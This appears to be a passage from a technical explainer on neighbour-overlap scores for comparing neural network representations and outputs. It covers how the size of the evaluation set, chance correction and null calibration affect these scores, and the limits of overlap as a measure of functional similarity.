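The three rules give the same k in the ten-class example and differ by up to a factor of 100 on ImageNet's validation set.

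Another option is to fix a distance instead of the number of neighbours. In the variable-k score of Koepke and colleagues, an input's threshold in each model is its similarity to, say, its tenth nearest neighbour in a small starting set. As the set grows, every new input whose similarity is above the threshold joins the neighbour set, so inputs in dense regions get more neighbours than those in sparse ones. The two models' neighbour sets can differ in size, so the score is their average Jaccard similarity.

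### From a thousand pairs to fifteen million

Koepke and colleagues tested how much the agreement between image and language models depends on the size of the evaluation set. They compared internal features of DINOv2 with those of the language model OpenLLaMA. They used the same 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions as queries throughout, but enlarged the set they searched for neighbours, first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from the web. They removed duplicates before the search because these would have inflated the overlap.

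When the number of pairs increased from 1,024 to 15 million, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Since there were 1,024 queries, a score of 0.001 at k = 1 means that the two models had the same nearest neighbour for only one query. At k = n/100, the overlap remained stable as the set grew. On a million pairs, the reported tendency of stronger language models to agree more with vision models disappeared at k = 10 but reappeared at k = n/100.

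The score at k = 10 is thousands of times the overlap expected by chance, which is below one in a million for a set of this size. Koepke and colleagues reply that the comparison with chance is irrelevant, because identical representations would agree at every k, and an overlap of about 1% shows only partial agreement.

They explain the drop with the example of a photographed car. A small set may contain only one other car, which is then the nearest neighbour in both models. In a large set, the image model can match the car to another in the same pose, while the language model matches its caption to one that names the same make. Both matches are reasonable. On this reading, the result at k = 10 with 1,024 pairs shows only that the models have similar broad categories, and the results from the large sets show that they organise the details differently. Most of the matches that remained in the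 large sets were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same photograph cropped a few pixels differently.

Neighbour overlap might fall in large sets whichever models are compared. To test this, the researchers also compared models of the same kind on up to a million pairs. At k = 1, the overlap between a smaller and a larger OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Both comparisons are within one model family, so high agreement is unsurprising. DINOv2 and CLIP, which are trained differently, agreed less, but their score was still much more stable than the score between an image model and a language model. Scores within one kind of model fell by at most a factor of two, while the image–text score at k = 1 fell by a factor of about 50.

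The drop also appeared when the best pair of layers was chosen anew at each size, and when other vision and language models were used. Captions of about 500 words, which a language model wrote for each image, raised the overlap, but it still fell. Comparing video and audio models with a language model showed the same pattern in sets of up to 100,000.

Results from within ImageNet's classes suggest that the models may share more than they seem to. Koepke and colleagues computed the rank correlation between the two models' distances separately for the images of each class. The image–text correlation reached 77 to 85% of the correlation between two vision models. So the agreement extends to images within a class, though two such images are usually much less alike than nearest neighbours among 15 million.

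### The make-up of the set

Adding images can raise the overlap at a fixed k. Koepke and colleagues found that pairs of vision models scored between 0.48 and 0.68 with one ImageNet image per class, and between 0.73 and 0.82 with twenty. With one image per class, all ten neighbours have to come from other classes, so the overlap depends on whether the models place the same classes near each other. With twenty, the 19 other images of the same class can fill all ten places. If the models separated the classes perfectly but ordered the images within each class at random, the expected overlap would be 10/19, or about 0.53. The observed scores are higher, so the models must also share some of the order within classes.

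Koepke and colleagues tested a different kind of addition, using a dataset with 12 generated images for each caption. Going from one image per caption to all 12 reduced the overlap at k = 10 from 0.119 to 0.012. For photographs with up to 11 captions each, it fell from 0.110 to 0.008. This happens because the nearest neighbours of a generated image are mostly the other images made from the same caption, while the language model has only one vector for that caption, so the caption's neighbours must be other captions.

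Here the score fell even with k = n/100. The variable-k score stayed stable in a version that treats all images of one caption as a single item. A proportional k therefore corrects for a set that becomes denser in both models alike, but not for one that becomes denser in only one of them.

### The crossing law

Shi, Han and colleagues replied to Koepke and colleagues in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026). They argue that the drop comes at least partly from a change of scale, and support this with a theorem they call the crossing law, about what determines the overlap.

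Suppose an input has $k$ nearest neighbours in model A, and a sphere of radius $\vartheta$ is centred on the same input in model B. Let $X$ be the number of A's neighbours outside the sphere and $Y$ the number of other inputs inside it, so the sphere contains $k - X + Y$ inputs. If $X = Y$, it contains exactly $k$ inputs, which are the nearest neighbours in B, and $X$ of A's neighbours have been replaced. For any other radius, the number of replaced neighbours lies between $X$ and $Y$.

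The theorem turns this counting argument into a statement about averages. It assumes that, once A's distances from the input are known, B's distances are independent of each other and have continuous distributions. Fixed models satisfy this when the inputs are independent random draws and B's distances vary continuously. Some radius then makes the expected values of $X$ and $Y$ equal. Call this common value $\kappa_i$ for input $i$. The expected number of replaced neighbours differs from $\kappa_i$ by at most $\sqrt{\kappa_i/2}$, which gives

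$$O_k \approx 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\kappa_i}{k}.$$

Inputs reduce the overlap only if they are in the neighbourhood under A or B but not both.

In the ten-class example with k = 10, a sphere that encloses a fraction $p$ of the 99 classmates leaves out $10(1-p)$ of A's neighbours and takes in $89p$ of the other classmates. These two counts are equal at $p = 10/99$, where both are 8.99. The law therefore gives an overlap of 1 − 8.99/10, or 0.10, which matches the direct calculation. The theorem doesn't guarantee such precision in general, since its margin of error can reach 0.22 in the overlap at k = 10 and 0.07 at k = 100.

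With a fixed $k$, the models are compared over shorter distances as the number of inputs $n$ grows, because each input's $k$ nearest neighbours are closer to it. If the inputs fill a region of $d$ dimensions evenly, the number within a distance $r$ is proportional to $n r^d$, so the distance to the $k$th nearest neighbour is proportional to $(k/n)^{1/d}$. With $d = 10$, going from 1,024 inputs to 15 million would reduce this distance to 38% of its original value.

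Koepke and colleagues measured the same effect. In DINOv2, the average cosine similarity of an image to its nearest neighbour rose from 0.799 in the set of 1,024 to 0.906 in the set of one million. For vectors of length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of about 0.63 and 0.43. In OpenLLaMA the similarity rose from 0.502 to 0.757.

Whether the overlap falls as the boundary moves in depends on how the models' disagreement changes with distance. Shi and colleagues derive an approximate rule,

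$$1 - O_k \approx \frac{d}{2}\,\overline{\sigma(r_k)},$$

where $r_k$ is the distance to the boundary, $\sigma(r)$ is the typical disagreement about inputs at distance $r$, as a fraction of $r$, and the bar stands for the average over inputs. Suppose that the models disagree by about 0.1 whatever the distance. That is 10% at a distance of 1 but 50% at a distance of 0.2, so ever more neighbours change places and the overlap goes to zero. If the disagreement shrinks in proportion to the distance, the overlap levels off between 0 and 1, and if it shrinks faster, the overlap rises towards 1. The derivation is heuristic, and Shi and colleagues state these long-run outcomes only as a conjecture.

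The rule also predicts that scores from large sets should match when k/n is the same, because the boundary then stays where it is.

### The test on growing sets of photographs

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions with nested sets of 256 to 16,384 captioned photographs from the COCO collection, again using internal features. Unlike Koepke and colleagues, they increased the number of queries along with the size of the set. At k = 10, the median overlap across 15 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model, fell from 0.091 to 0.0085.

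The overlap fell more slowly for other pairs. Each doubling of the set lowered it by about 33% for image–text pairs, 14% for pairs of vision models, and less than 1% for language models that differed only in their random seed. Chance overlap halves with each doubling. The overlap of the two models in the ten-class example, which share only the classes, also halves when the set is large. The overlap of the image–text pairs fell more slowly than this, so they share more than one division into categories. Their agreement weakens at finer scales but doesn't stop at a particular one.

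At equal k/n, the median scores for k = 100 were within 4% of those for k = 10. A score with 10 neighbours among 1,000 inputs is therefore comparable to one with 100 among 10,000. For k = 1 the difference was up to 19%. Shi and colleagues fixed the tolerance in advance and repeated the test with sentence encoders, which are language models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. The scores for k = 10 and k = 100 again agreed within that tolerance.

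These results fit the crossing law but do not fully test it. Shi and colleagues had planned to estimate how the two models' distances are related and use that estimate to predict the overlap in new cases. None of their estimation methods passed a preliminary check on synthetic data, so they did not run the test. They also found no model pairs with a rising overlap, but their way of classifying the curves would have missed one, so that part of the conjecture remains untested.

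### What the two accounts agree on

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both hold that a fixed k measures finer structure in a larger set, and both find that the score is stable when k grows in proportion to the size of the set. Koepke and colleagues themselves call the small set a coarse test. Both groups find that image–text agreement weakens much faster at fine scales than agreement between models of the same kind.

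They dispute how much the fall from 0.135 to 0.008 reveals about the models. Shi and colleagues are right that neither figure corrects the other, since the two measure overlap at different distances. But a change of scale does not by itself lower the overlap. Two identical models would score 1 at every size, and two language models with different seeds lost hardly any overlap. The image–text score falls because those models disagree more, relative to distance, about inputs that are close together. The crossing law explains how a larger set exposes this disagreement, but does not undermine the finding that it exists.

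### Reporting a score

The evidence favours reporting the overlap as a curve across values of k rather than as a single value. Once a program has ranked an input's neighbours in both models, it can compute the overlap for many values of k with little extra computation. A logarithmic axis, with k = 1, 3, 10, 30 and so on, leaves room for small neighbourhoods, and a second line for the chance overlap, k/(n−1), shows how much of the rise at large k is expected by chance. To get a single number, *GroupEnc* (2023), a paper on dimensionality reduction, takes the area under a chance-corrected curve with k on a logarithmic scale, which gives small neighbourhoods more weight without a hard cut-off.

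Readers also need to know n, how many inputs each class has, and which set the models searched for neighbours. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, for example, states that both queries and neighbours came from the same 3,277 held-out objects, and that the chance overlap was about 0.0031. If the search had covered all 16,384 objects in the dataset, ten neighbours would have made up 0.06% of the set instead of 0.3%, and the score would have measured similarity at a finer scale. Readers need to know about duplicates and multiple captions per image too, since either can change the score several-fold even if the models don't change.

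Scores from sets of different sizes are best compared at the same k/n, with k greater than 1. For two classifiers on a balanced labelled set, the class size suggests useful values of k. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so k = 10 mostly measures order within classes. Two models that agreed only on the classes would be expected to score 10/49, or about 0.20. At k = 49 the score measures the division into classes, and at k = 500 it measures which classes the models place close together.

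## How much overlap chance produces and how to correct for it

Two unrelated models still share some neighbours by chance. The expected overlap is k/(n−1) for k neighbours among n inputs, so for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098. An overlap score is hard to interpret without knowing how far it lies above this level.

### Why chance overlap is k/(n−1)

Suppose we shuffle model B's vectors among the photographs, so that photograph 7, for example, gets the vector B produced for photograph 512. B's vectors keep their arrangement, but they no longer match A's vectors photograph by photograph.

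Pick any input i. Its neighbour set in model A has k members, and the shuffle doesn't affect them. Its neighbour set in model B also has k members, and because the shuffle assigned the numbers at random, every selection of k from the other n−1 inputs is equally likely. Each of A's k neighbours is therefore in B's set with probability k/(n−1). The expected number of shared neighbours is

$$k\cdot\frac{k}{n-1},$$

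and dividing by k gives an expected overlap of k/(n−1). This holds for every input, so it also holds for the average over inputs.

The argument doesn't depend on the width of the layers, so it works for logits as well as for features. Gröger and colleagues prove the formula for two models whose vectors are independent random draws. Shi and colleagues prove it for any two fixed sets of vectors under a random shuffle, as long as there are no ties or the program breaks them at random. The formula therefore holds even if model B has hubs, which are inputs that appear in many neighbour sets, because the shuffle randomises which inputs are hubs.

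With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, each classifier's neighbour sets have 10,240 entries in total, and about 100 of them would match the other classifier's by chance. For about nine inputs in ten, the two sets would have no neighbours in common. Chance overlap is much higher in small evaluation sets. *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations* (2026) compares several models' internal vectors for 108 sentences, using 15 neighbours per sentence, which gives a chance overlap of 15/107, or 0.14.

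### The simple correction

If s is the measured overlap and c the chance overlap, the corrected score is

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

The corrected overlap is 0 at the chance level, 1 for identical neighbour sets, and negative if the models share fewer neighbours than expected by chance. The error consistency of Geirhos and colleagues has the same form. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) applies this correction to neighbour overlap with k = 10. It compares language models by the internal direction that most promotes each word, so words take the place of inputs.

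The size of the correction depends on k and n:

| Comparison | n | k | Overlap | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-input example | 6 | 1 | 0.167 | 0.2 | −0.04 |
| Six-input example | 6 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, from Koepke and colleagues | 1,024 | 10 | 0.135 | 0.0098 | 0.126 |
| Median image–text pair, from Shi and colleagues | 256 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
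| Median image–text pair, from Shi and colleagues | 16,384 | 10 | 0.0085 | 0.0006 | 0.0079 |

The last three rows compare internal features. Almost all of the 0.43 overlap is due to chance, even though it is much higher than the 0.135 overlap. In the six-input example with k = 1, the two classifiers' overlap is below chance even though they agree on the label of every input.

Chance overlap is the same for all pairs of models at a given k and n, so correcting for it never changes how the pairs rank. The correction matters when comparing results across different neighbourhood sizes or evaluation sets.

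### The chance level of CKA

CKA, which compares the two models' similarities over all pairs of inputs, has no such fixed chance level. Shi and colleagues give its expected value after a random shuffle as

$$\frac{\sqrt{P_A P_B}}{n-1},$$

where $P$ is the participation ratio, the effective number of directions in which a model's features vary. If the features of both models vary equally in 200 directions, CKA on 1,024 inputs is 200/1,023 by chance, or about 0.20. This is twenty times the chance overlap at k = 10.

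Wider layers tend to have more effective directions. Gröger and colleagues find that in the simplest case, where random features vary equally in all d directions, the chance level grows roughly as d/n while d is small relative to n. A wider model can therefore score higher on the same inputs without being more similar to the model it is compared with.

This happens because random vectors with very many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other. Each model's table of similarities then has large entries on the diagonal, where an input is compared with itself, and entries near zero elsewhere. Any two such tables look alike, however the inputs are matched. Gröger and colleagues prove that this also distorts the score of models that are related. In their construction, two models share part of their signal and have a true CKA of, for example, 0.25, but with a fixed number of inputs, the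 measured CKA approaches 1 as the layers get wider.

A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal and has an expected value of 0 under shuffling. To compare models of different widths, researchers can use this version or estimate the chance level from their own data.

### Null calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose a way to make this estimate for any similarity score, which they call null calibration. One computes the real score, shuffles the inputs of one model, computes the score again, and repeats the shuffle K times. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of the real and shuffled scores taken together. With 200 shuffles, this is the 191st smallest of 201 values. For a score with a maximum of 1, the calibrated score is

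$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

The p-value is (1 + the number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real score) / (K + 1), where K is the number of shuffles. With 200 shuffles, it can't be lower than 1/201, or about 0.005, so a very small p-value requires many shuffles.

The formula for the calibrated score resembles the simple correction but subtracts a high percentile of the shuffled scores instead of their average. Unrelated models then score exactly 0 at least 95% of the time, whereas the simple correction gives them small positive or negative scores. However, the calibrated score depends on the percentile chosen.

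The two corrections differ only slightly for neighbour overlap. With n = 1,024 and k = 10, the chance overlap at a single input has a standard deviation of about 0.03. If the inputs were independent, the standard deviation of the average over all inputs would be about 0.001, and the threshold would be about 0.0114. An overlap of 0.135 would then be corrected to 0.125, compared with 0.126 under the simple correction. The inputs are not independent, because nearby inputs share neighbours, but the shuffles reflect the actual spread.

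The procedure also takes little compute, because a program finds each model's neighbours once and every shuffle only renumbers them. Gröger and colleagues recommend at least 200 shuffles, and report that 200 take 52 milliseconds for one pair of layers on a single graphics card.

They tested the method on unrelated random vectors, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 dimensions. Raw CKA rose with the ratio of dimensions to inputs, while raw neighbour overlap hardly depended on the number of dimensions. Both calibrated scores stayed at zero, and the false positive rate was at most the intended 5%.

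### Taking the best of many layer pairs

It is rarely clear which layer of one model to compare with which layer of another, so many studies compute the score for every pair and report the highest. With 12 layers in one model and 24 in the other, the reported score is the highest of 288.

The highest of 288 scores is above average even if the models are unrelated. If the scores were independent and had the standard deviation of 0.001 given earlier, the highest would be about 0.013, nearly three standard deviations above the mean of 0.0098. Adjacent layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances at a high score. The problem is worse for CKA because its chance level also differs between layers.

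Calibrating each layer pair separately doesn't solve this. Every pair has up to a 5% chance of exceeding its own threshold, so about 14 of the 288 could do so by luck, and the search would pick the best of them. When Gröger and colleagues compared models made of random numbers, the highest CKA increased with the number of layers, and some inflation remained after they calibrated each pair.

The correction calibrates the highest score against shuffled data. Each shuffle applies the same reordering to all layers of one model. The program then recomputes all 288 scores and keeps the highest, and these maxima set the threshold. Sharing one reordering preserves the resemblance between adjacent layers, so the shuffled maxima arise in the same way as the real one. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* uses the same procedure.

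### The test on 204 pairs of models

Gröger and colleagues then re-examined Huh and colleagues' finding that stronger language models resemble vision models more. They compared 12 language models with 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They took internal features from every layer, used k = 10 for neighbour overlap, and reported the highest score over all layer pairs. The ratio of width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, high enough for CKA to rise considerably by chance.

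For each score, they computed its correlation with the capability ranking of the language models, before and after calibration:

| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

All 204 pairs had p-values below 0.05 on both CKA and neighbour overlap, so every pair of models was related to some extent. Calibration weakened the trend for linear CKA, removing about half of the correlation, but removed almost none for neighbour overlap. Similarly, in a comparison of video and language models, calibrated CKA showed no trend, while neighbour overlap rose with language-model capability for the two largest video models.

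From these results, Gröger and colleagues conclude that capable models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Part of their evidence about distances comes from a version of CKA in which similarity falls with distance $r$ as $\exp(-r^2/2\sigma^2)$. With σ = 0.1, the raw scores were close to 1, but so were the scores after shuffling, and most pairs were not significant.

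That test may have been unable to detect agreement on local distances, even if it existed. On 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, Koepke and colleagues found that an image was typically about 0.63 away from its nearest neighbour in DINOv2. If the features here had similar spacing, even nearest neighbours would have a similarity of around $e^{-20}$. The off-diagonal entries in both tables would then be almost zero, too small to affect the score.

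### Can calibration reverse a trend?

Shi and colleagues object that calibrating a maximum over layers can remove or reverse a trend. The threshold for the maximum is close to the highest chance level of any layer pair. For CKA, that level depends on how many effective directions the features have, and it may grow faster with model size than the raw score does. If it does, calibration lowers larger models' scores by more than their raw scores had risen.

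To test this, they compared four families of language models with the same 17 vision models, again on internal features and 1,024 Wikipedia pairs. They measured a trend as the rank correlation between score and language-model size, averaged over the vision models. These are the trends in the highest score over layers:

| Language models | CKA, raw | CKA, calibrated | Overlap, raw | Overlap, calibrated |
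|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The highest CKA rose by 0.014 from the smallest to the largest LLaMA-1 model, but its threshold rose by 0.033, so calibration turned the trend negative. In Pythia, the score rose faster than the threshold, so the trend stayed positive after calibration. Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop of at least 0.10 in Pythia but did not find it.

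In BLOOMZ, the score (the best match with a vision model) usually came from the last tenth of the language model's layers, while the threshold (the highest chance level) came from the first two layers at most model sizes. Subtracting the best-matching layer pair's own threshold instead brought the trend back to 0.76. This does not explain the LLaMA-1 result, because both the score and the threshold came from late layers there. Calibrating each layer pair before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, to −0.88, although Shi and colleagues had expected it to stay positive.

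With the layers fixed in advance, at the middle or the end of each model, calibrated CKA still increased with size in all four families. The disappearance of the CKA trend is therefore weak evidence against convergence in overall geometry. The evidence for convergence is also weak, because the LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for any trend to reach significance.

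The objection does not undermine the result for neighbour overlap. The chance level of overlap is k/(n−1) at every layer pair, so the threshold hardly changes from one model to the next, and calibration moved the trend by at most 0.06 in any family. The same should hold for debiased CKA, whose chance level is zero everywhere, and it does in these four families. This is hard to reconcile with the fall from 0.65 to −0.01 that Gröger and colleagues report for debiased CKA across all their pairs.

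Calibration also does not correct for choices made earlier in the analysis. At the middle layers of BLOOMZ, chance-corrected neighbour overlap rose with model size (a trend of 0.84) when Shi and colleagues cut off extreme feature values, as Huh and colleagues had done, but fell (a trend of −0.92) without the cut-off.

### Shuffling within classes

A random shuffle simulates two unrelated models, but two competent classifiers are always related because both have learned to separate the same classes. For classifiers, a significant result therefore mostly confirms that both of them work. The two models in the ten-class example share only the classes, yet at k = 10 null calibration would give them the lowest possible p-value and a calibrated score of about 0.09.

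A stricter control is to shuffle model B's vectors only among images of the same class, so that each cat image gets the vector of another cat image. This preserves how the classes are separated and arranged, and destroys only the match between individual images. If the real overlap is higher than the overlap after such shuffles, the models also agree on some of the structure within classes.

The average overlap after a within-class shuffle also has an exact formula. For an input $i$ of class $c$, let $a_i(g)$ be the number of its neighbours in model A that belong to class $g$. Let $\bar b_c(g)$ be the average number of neighbours from class $g$ that model B gives to images of class $c$, and let $m_g$ be the number of images in class $g$, not counting $i$ itself. By the same reasoning as in the proof above, the expected overlap at input $i$ is

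$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_g \frac{a_i(g)\,\bar b_c(g)}{m_g}.$$

If all neighbours come from the image's own class, this reduces to the baseline for perfectly separated classes, which is 10/49 on ImageNet's validation set at k = 10. Less accurate models have a lower baseline. For example, if six of the ten neighbours come from the image's own class in both models, that class contributes 0.07 to the baseline, and the other classes add at most 0.03.

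Suppose two classifiers with perfectly separated classes have an overlap of 0.35 on this set. The ordinary chance overlap is 0.0002, so the simple correction leaves the score at 0.35. Using the within-class baseline of 0.204 in place of c gives a corrected score of (0.35 − 0.204)/(1 − 0.204), or 0.18.

The control stops working when k is one less than the class size. In the six-input example with k = 2, the overlap is 1, but every shuffle within the two groups also gives 1, so the p-value is 1.

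One could also shuffle only among images that receive the same pair of predicted labels, such as those that A labels "cat" and B labels "dog". Every shuffle then preserves the agreement rate, and any overlap above the shuffled level is similarity that the predicted labels don't account for.

Restricted shuffles are a standard tool in statistics. Gröger and colleagues recommend them for grouped data, where free shuffling can make p-values too small. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026) uses neighbour overlap with k = 10 and CKA to compare how vision models represent pictures of written words with how text and speech models represent the same words. Its control, which is similar to a within-class shuffle, shuffles words only among words of equal length, so that length alone cannot produce a high score. Even an untrained vision network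 scored above every shuffle. That network has not learned meaning, so the words must have shared some other property, perhaps spelling. A within-class shuffle has the same weakness, because two classifiers may score above it when both group cats by background colour.

Other studies separate coarse from fine agreement without shuffling labelled classes. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) divides the inputs of vision and language models into clusters and finds much stronger alignment between the cluster centres than within the clusters. *Escaping Plato's Cave* (2025) compares the features of images with those of their true captions, of unrelated captions, and of captions that differ from the true one only in detail. This last group serves the same purpose as the within-class shuffle, since it keeps the general subject and changes the details.

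## Whether overlap between outputs measures functional similarity

Nearly all published overlap scores compare internal features, but the formula works for any vectors, including logits and probabilities. It is tempting to read a score computed from outputs as a measure of functional similarity. The argument for this reading runs as follows:

1. What a classifier does on a set of inputs is to produce its outputs.
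2. The neighbour sets of the outputs summarise them.
3. So classifiers whose outputs have the same neighbour sets do the same thing, and the more neighbours they share, the more alike they are in function.

Functional similarity is by definition similarity of outputs, but this definition leaves open which outputs matter. A photo app may show only the predicted label, while a hospital may use the probabilities to decide which scans a doctor should check. Measured overlap between outputs also covers only the inputs in the evaluation set.

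The claim that neighbour sets summarise a classifier's outputs is weak, because the sets record which inputs get similar outputs but not what those outputs are or how far apart they lie. Two classifiers with different outputs can therefore have the same neighbour sets, and even a small difference in outputs can change the sets.

### Same neighbours, different labels

Suppose an evaluation set has 100 images in each of ten classes, and model A labels all of them correctly. Model B produces the same logits as A, but with the cat and dog logits swapped. Reordering the coordinates leaves the neighbours unchanged, so the overlap is 1 at every k. But B labels every cat as a dog and every dog as a cat, so the agreement rate is 0.8. If B instead rotated all ten logits by one place, the models would disagree on every image and the overlap would still be 1.

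Klabunde and colleagues object to using representational measures on outputs because outputs, unlike the neurons of an internal layer, have a fixed order. A score that ignores this order treats two models as equivalent even if they assign 100% probability to different classes.

Euclidean distances also don't change if model B instead adds 100 to the cat logit of every image. The overlap is again 1, even though model B now labels every image "cat" and the agreement rate drops to 0.1. Smaller shifts of this kind are realistic, because a classifier trained on many cats and few dogs tends to have higher cat logits on all images. Cosine similarity is affected by the shift but not by the swap.

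Farmahinifarahani and Lopes (2023), in *Black Boxes, White Noise*, provide some evidence that it matters whether a measure ignores which class is which. Using a collection of 56,355 classifiers from the code-sharing site GitHub, they tested how well three measures distinguish similar classifiers from dissimilar ones. Spearman's rank correlation between the outputs was right in 94% of cases. Canonical correlation analysis, which ignores which class is which because it looks for matching linear combinations of the outputs, was wrong most often. The measures also differ in other ways, so the test doesn't show that this difference caused the result.

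Two accurate classifiers for the same classes can't differ by a swap. If their accuracies are $a$ and $b$, both are right on a fraction of at least $a+b-1$ of the inputs, so two classifiers with 90% accuracy agree on at least 80%. A swap is more likely to come from tampering or from two programs that number the classes differently, and the agreement rate reveals it. The objection therefore rules out using overlap alone to measure functional similarity, but not using it alongside the agreement rate.

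### Same labels, different neighbours

In the six-input example, the two models' labels match on every input, but their overlap at k = 1 is 1/6. In the ten-class example, where both models separate the classes perfectly, the overlap at k = 10 is 0.10.

If only labels count as function, these scores are wrong. If confidence counts too, the models do differ and a score below 1 is correct, but the score doesn't show how much they differ. Suppose both models give each of the 100 cat images a cat probability between 0.999 and 1, with the remainder on "dog", but rank the images in unrelated orders. Their probabilities for any image differ by at most 0.001, which few users would notice, but the expected overlap among the cats at k = 10 is still about 0.10.

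A low overlap between outputs is therefore weak evidence of a functional difference, especially when k is much smaller than the classes.

### Ties among confident outputs

If the outputs are only labels, the program has to break ties at random. Suppose model A gives an image's label to $a$ images in total, model B gives its label for that image to $b$ images, and $s$ other images have the same labels as this one in both models. For k smaller than both groups, the expected overlap at that image is

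$$\frac{k\,s}{(a-1)(b-1)}.$$

With identical labels and 100 images per class, this is k/99, as in the ten-class example. The score then depends on k and on how the two groupings match, so one can compute it from the labels without finding neighbours.

Probabilities can come close to this situation. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) averaged a network's probability vectors for each of the ten handwritten digits in MNIST and found that the distances between the averages ranged from 1.37 to 1.40. The largest possible distance between two probability vectors is √2, or about 1.41, which occurs when each has all its probability on a different class. The network therefore gave most images probabilities close to 0 or 1. MNIST is easy, and outputs on harder images are probably more spread out.

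Among such confident outputs, rounding may decide which images are neighbours. Suppose one image gets 99.99% for "cat" and 0.01% for "dog", and another gets 99.98% and 0.02%. Their cosine similarity is about $1 - 5\times10^{-9}$, which rounds to exactly 1 in the 32-bit arithmetic that neural networks commonly use. Subtracting the vectors first and then computing the Euclidean distance avoids most of the rounding, but the differences between the outputs are still too small to matter to a user.

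Ambiguous inputs have more informative neighbours. In the same experiment, one handwritten 6 was about 0.7 away from the averages for both 5 and 6, and about 1.2 away from the other averages. An output split evenly between "5" and "6" would give these distances. The nearest neighbours of such a digit are others with similarly split outputs, so two networks that share these neighbours give ambiguous outputs for the same digits.

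### Constants and temperature

Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits leaves its softmax probabilities unchanged but can change its nearest neighbours. For example, adding 10 to each of the logits 2, 1 and −1 moves the vector by 10√3, or about 17, probably giving it different neighbours. If two models gave identical probabilities but one model's logits were shifted by a different large random constant for each image, the overlap on logits could be close to chance.

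Subtracting the average of an image's logits from each logit removes the constant. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) instead subtracts the logit of a reference label before comparing two models' logits, which also removes the constant. For neighbour sets, subtracting the average is better because it treats all classes alike, whereas with a reference label the distances between images would depend on which label was chosen.

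Ordinary training gives some protection. The usual loss function pushes the correct class's logit up by as much as it pushes the others down in total, so under plain gradient descent the sum of the final layer's weights over all classes stays at its random starting value, which is usually small. Other training methods don't guarantee a fixed sum, and subtracting the average takes almost no computation.

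Temperature scaling has the opposite effect. It divides a model's logits by a number T, usually to make the model's confidence match its accuracy. This leaves the labels and the logits' neighbour sets unchanged, but it changes the probabilities and may change their neighbour sets. With T = 2, model A's probabilities for inputs d, e and f in the six-input example change from .70, .85 and .95 to about .60, .70 and .81, so the nearest neighbour of e changes from f to d. At k = 1, the overlap between model A and its rescaled version is 5/6 when computed from probabilities and 1 when computed from logit differences.

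The two versions are functionally the same only if nobody uses the probabilities. A hospital that sends every scan below 80% confidence to a doctor would send more scans after the rescaling, while the photo app would work as before.

### What neighbour sets keep that labels lose

Labels can exaggerate or hide differences between classifiers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a two-class example in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Outputs of (0.49, 0.51) and (0.51, 0.49) are nearly equal but give different labels. Outputs of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.51, 0.49) give the same label, although the first is almost certain and the second is close to a guess. A small shift across the decision boundary needn't change an image's neighbours much, but a large change in confidence usually does.

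Neighbour sets also depend on which classes a model nearly confuses. Suppose two models label a photograph "wolf" with 80% probability, but one gives most of the remaining probability to "husky" and the other to "fox". The photograph's neighbours are then likely to include husky pictures classified with low confidence in the first model, and fox pictures classified with low confidence in the second. Doimo and colleagues found a good deal of this structure in the output layer, where the images of each class form a cluster and the arrangement of the clusters resembles the relationships in meaning between the classes.

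Another advantage is that neighbour sets can be compared even when the classifiers have different classes. If one model sorts photographs by type of animal and another sorts the same photographs by type of vehicle, their agreement rate is meaningless, but one can still check whether they group the photographs in the same way.

These advantages of measuring overlap on outputs are largely untested in practice. No published experiment appears to compare two classifiers by the neighbour overlap of their logits or probabilities. Doimo and colleagues used the output layer, but compared it with earlier layers of the same network. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) is more typical in that it compares activations in the layers of language models.

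The nearest relative is a method called SAC, which Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, developed to detect stolen classifiers. It computes the similarity, such as the cosine, between a model's outputs for every pair of $n$ inputs. If $C_A(i,j)$ is the similarity in model A, the distance between two models is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|C_A(i,j)-C_B(i,j)\right|.$$

SAC therefore compares relationships between outputs, as neighbour overlap does, but it uses all pairs of inputs and the size of each similarity.

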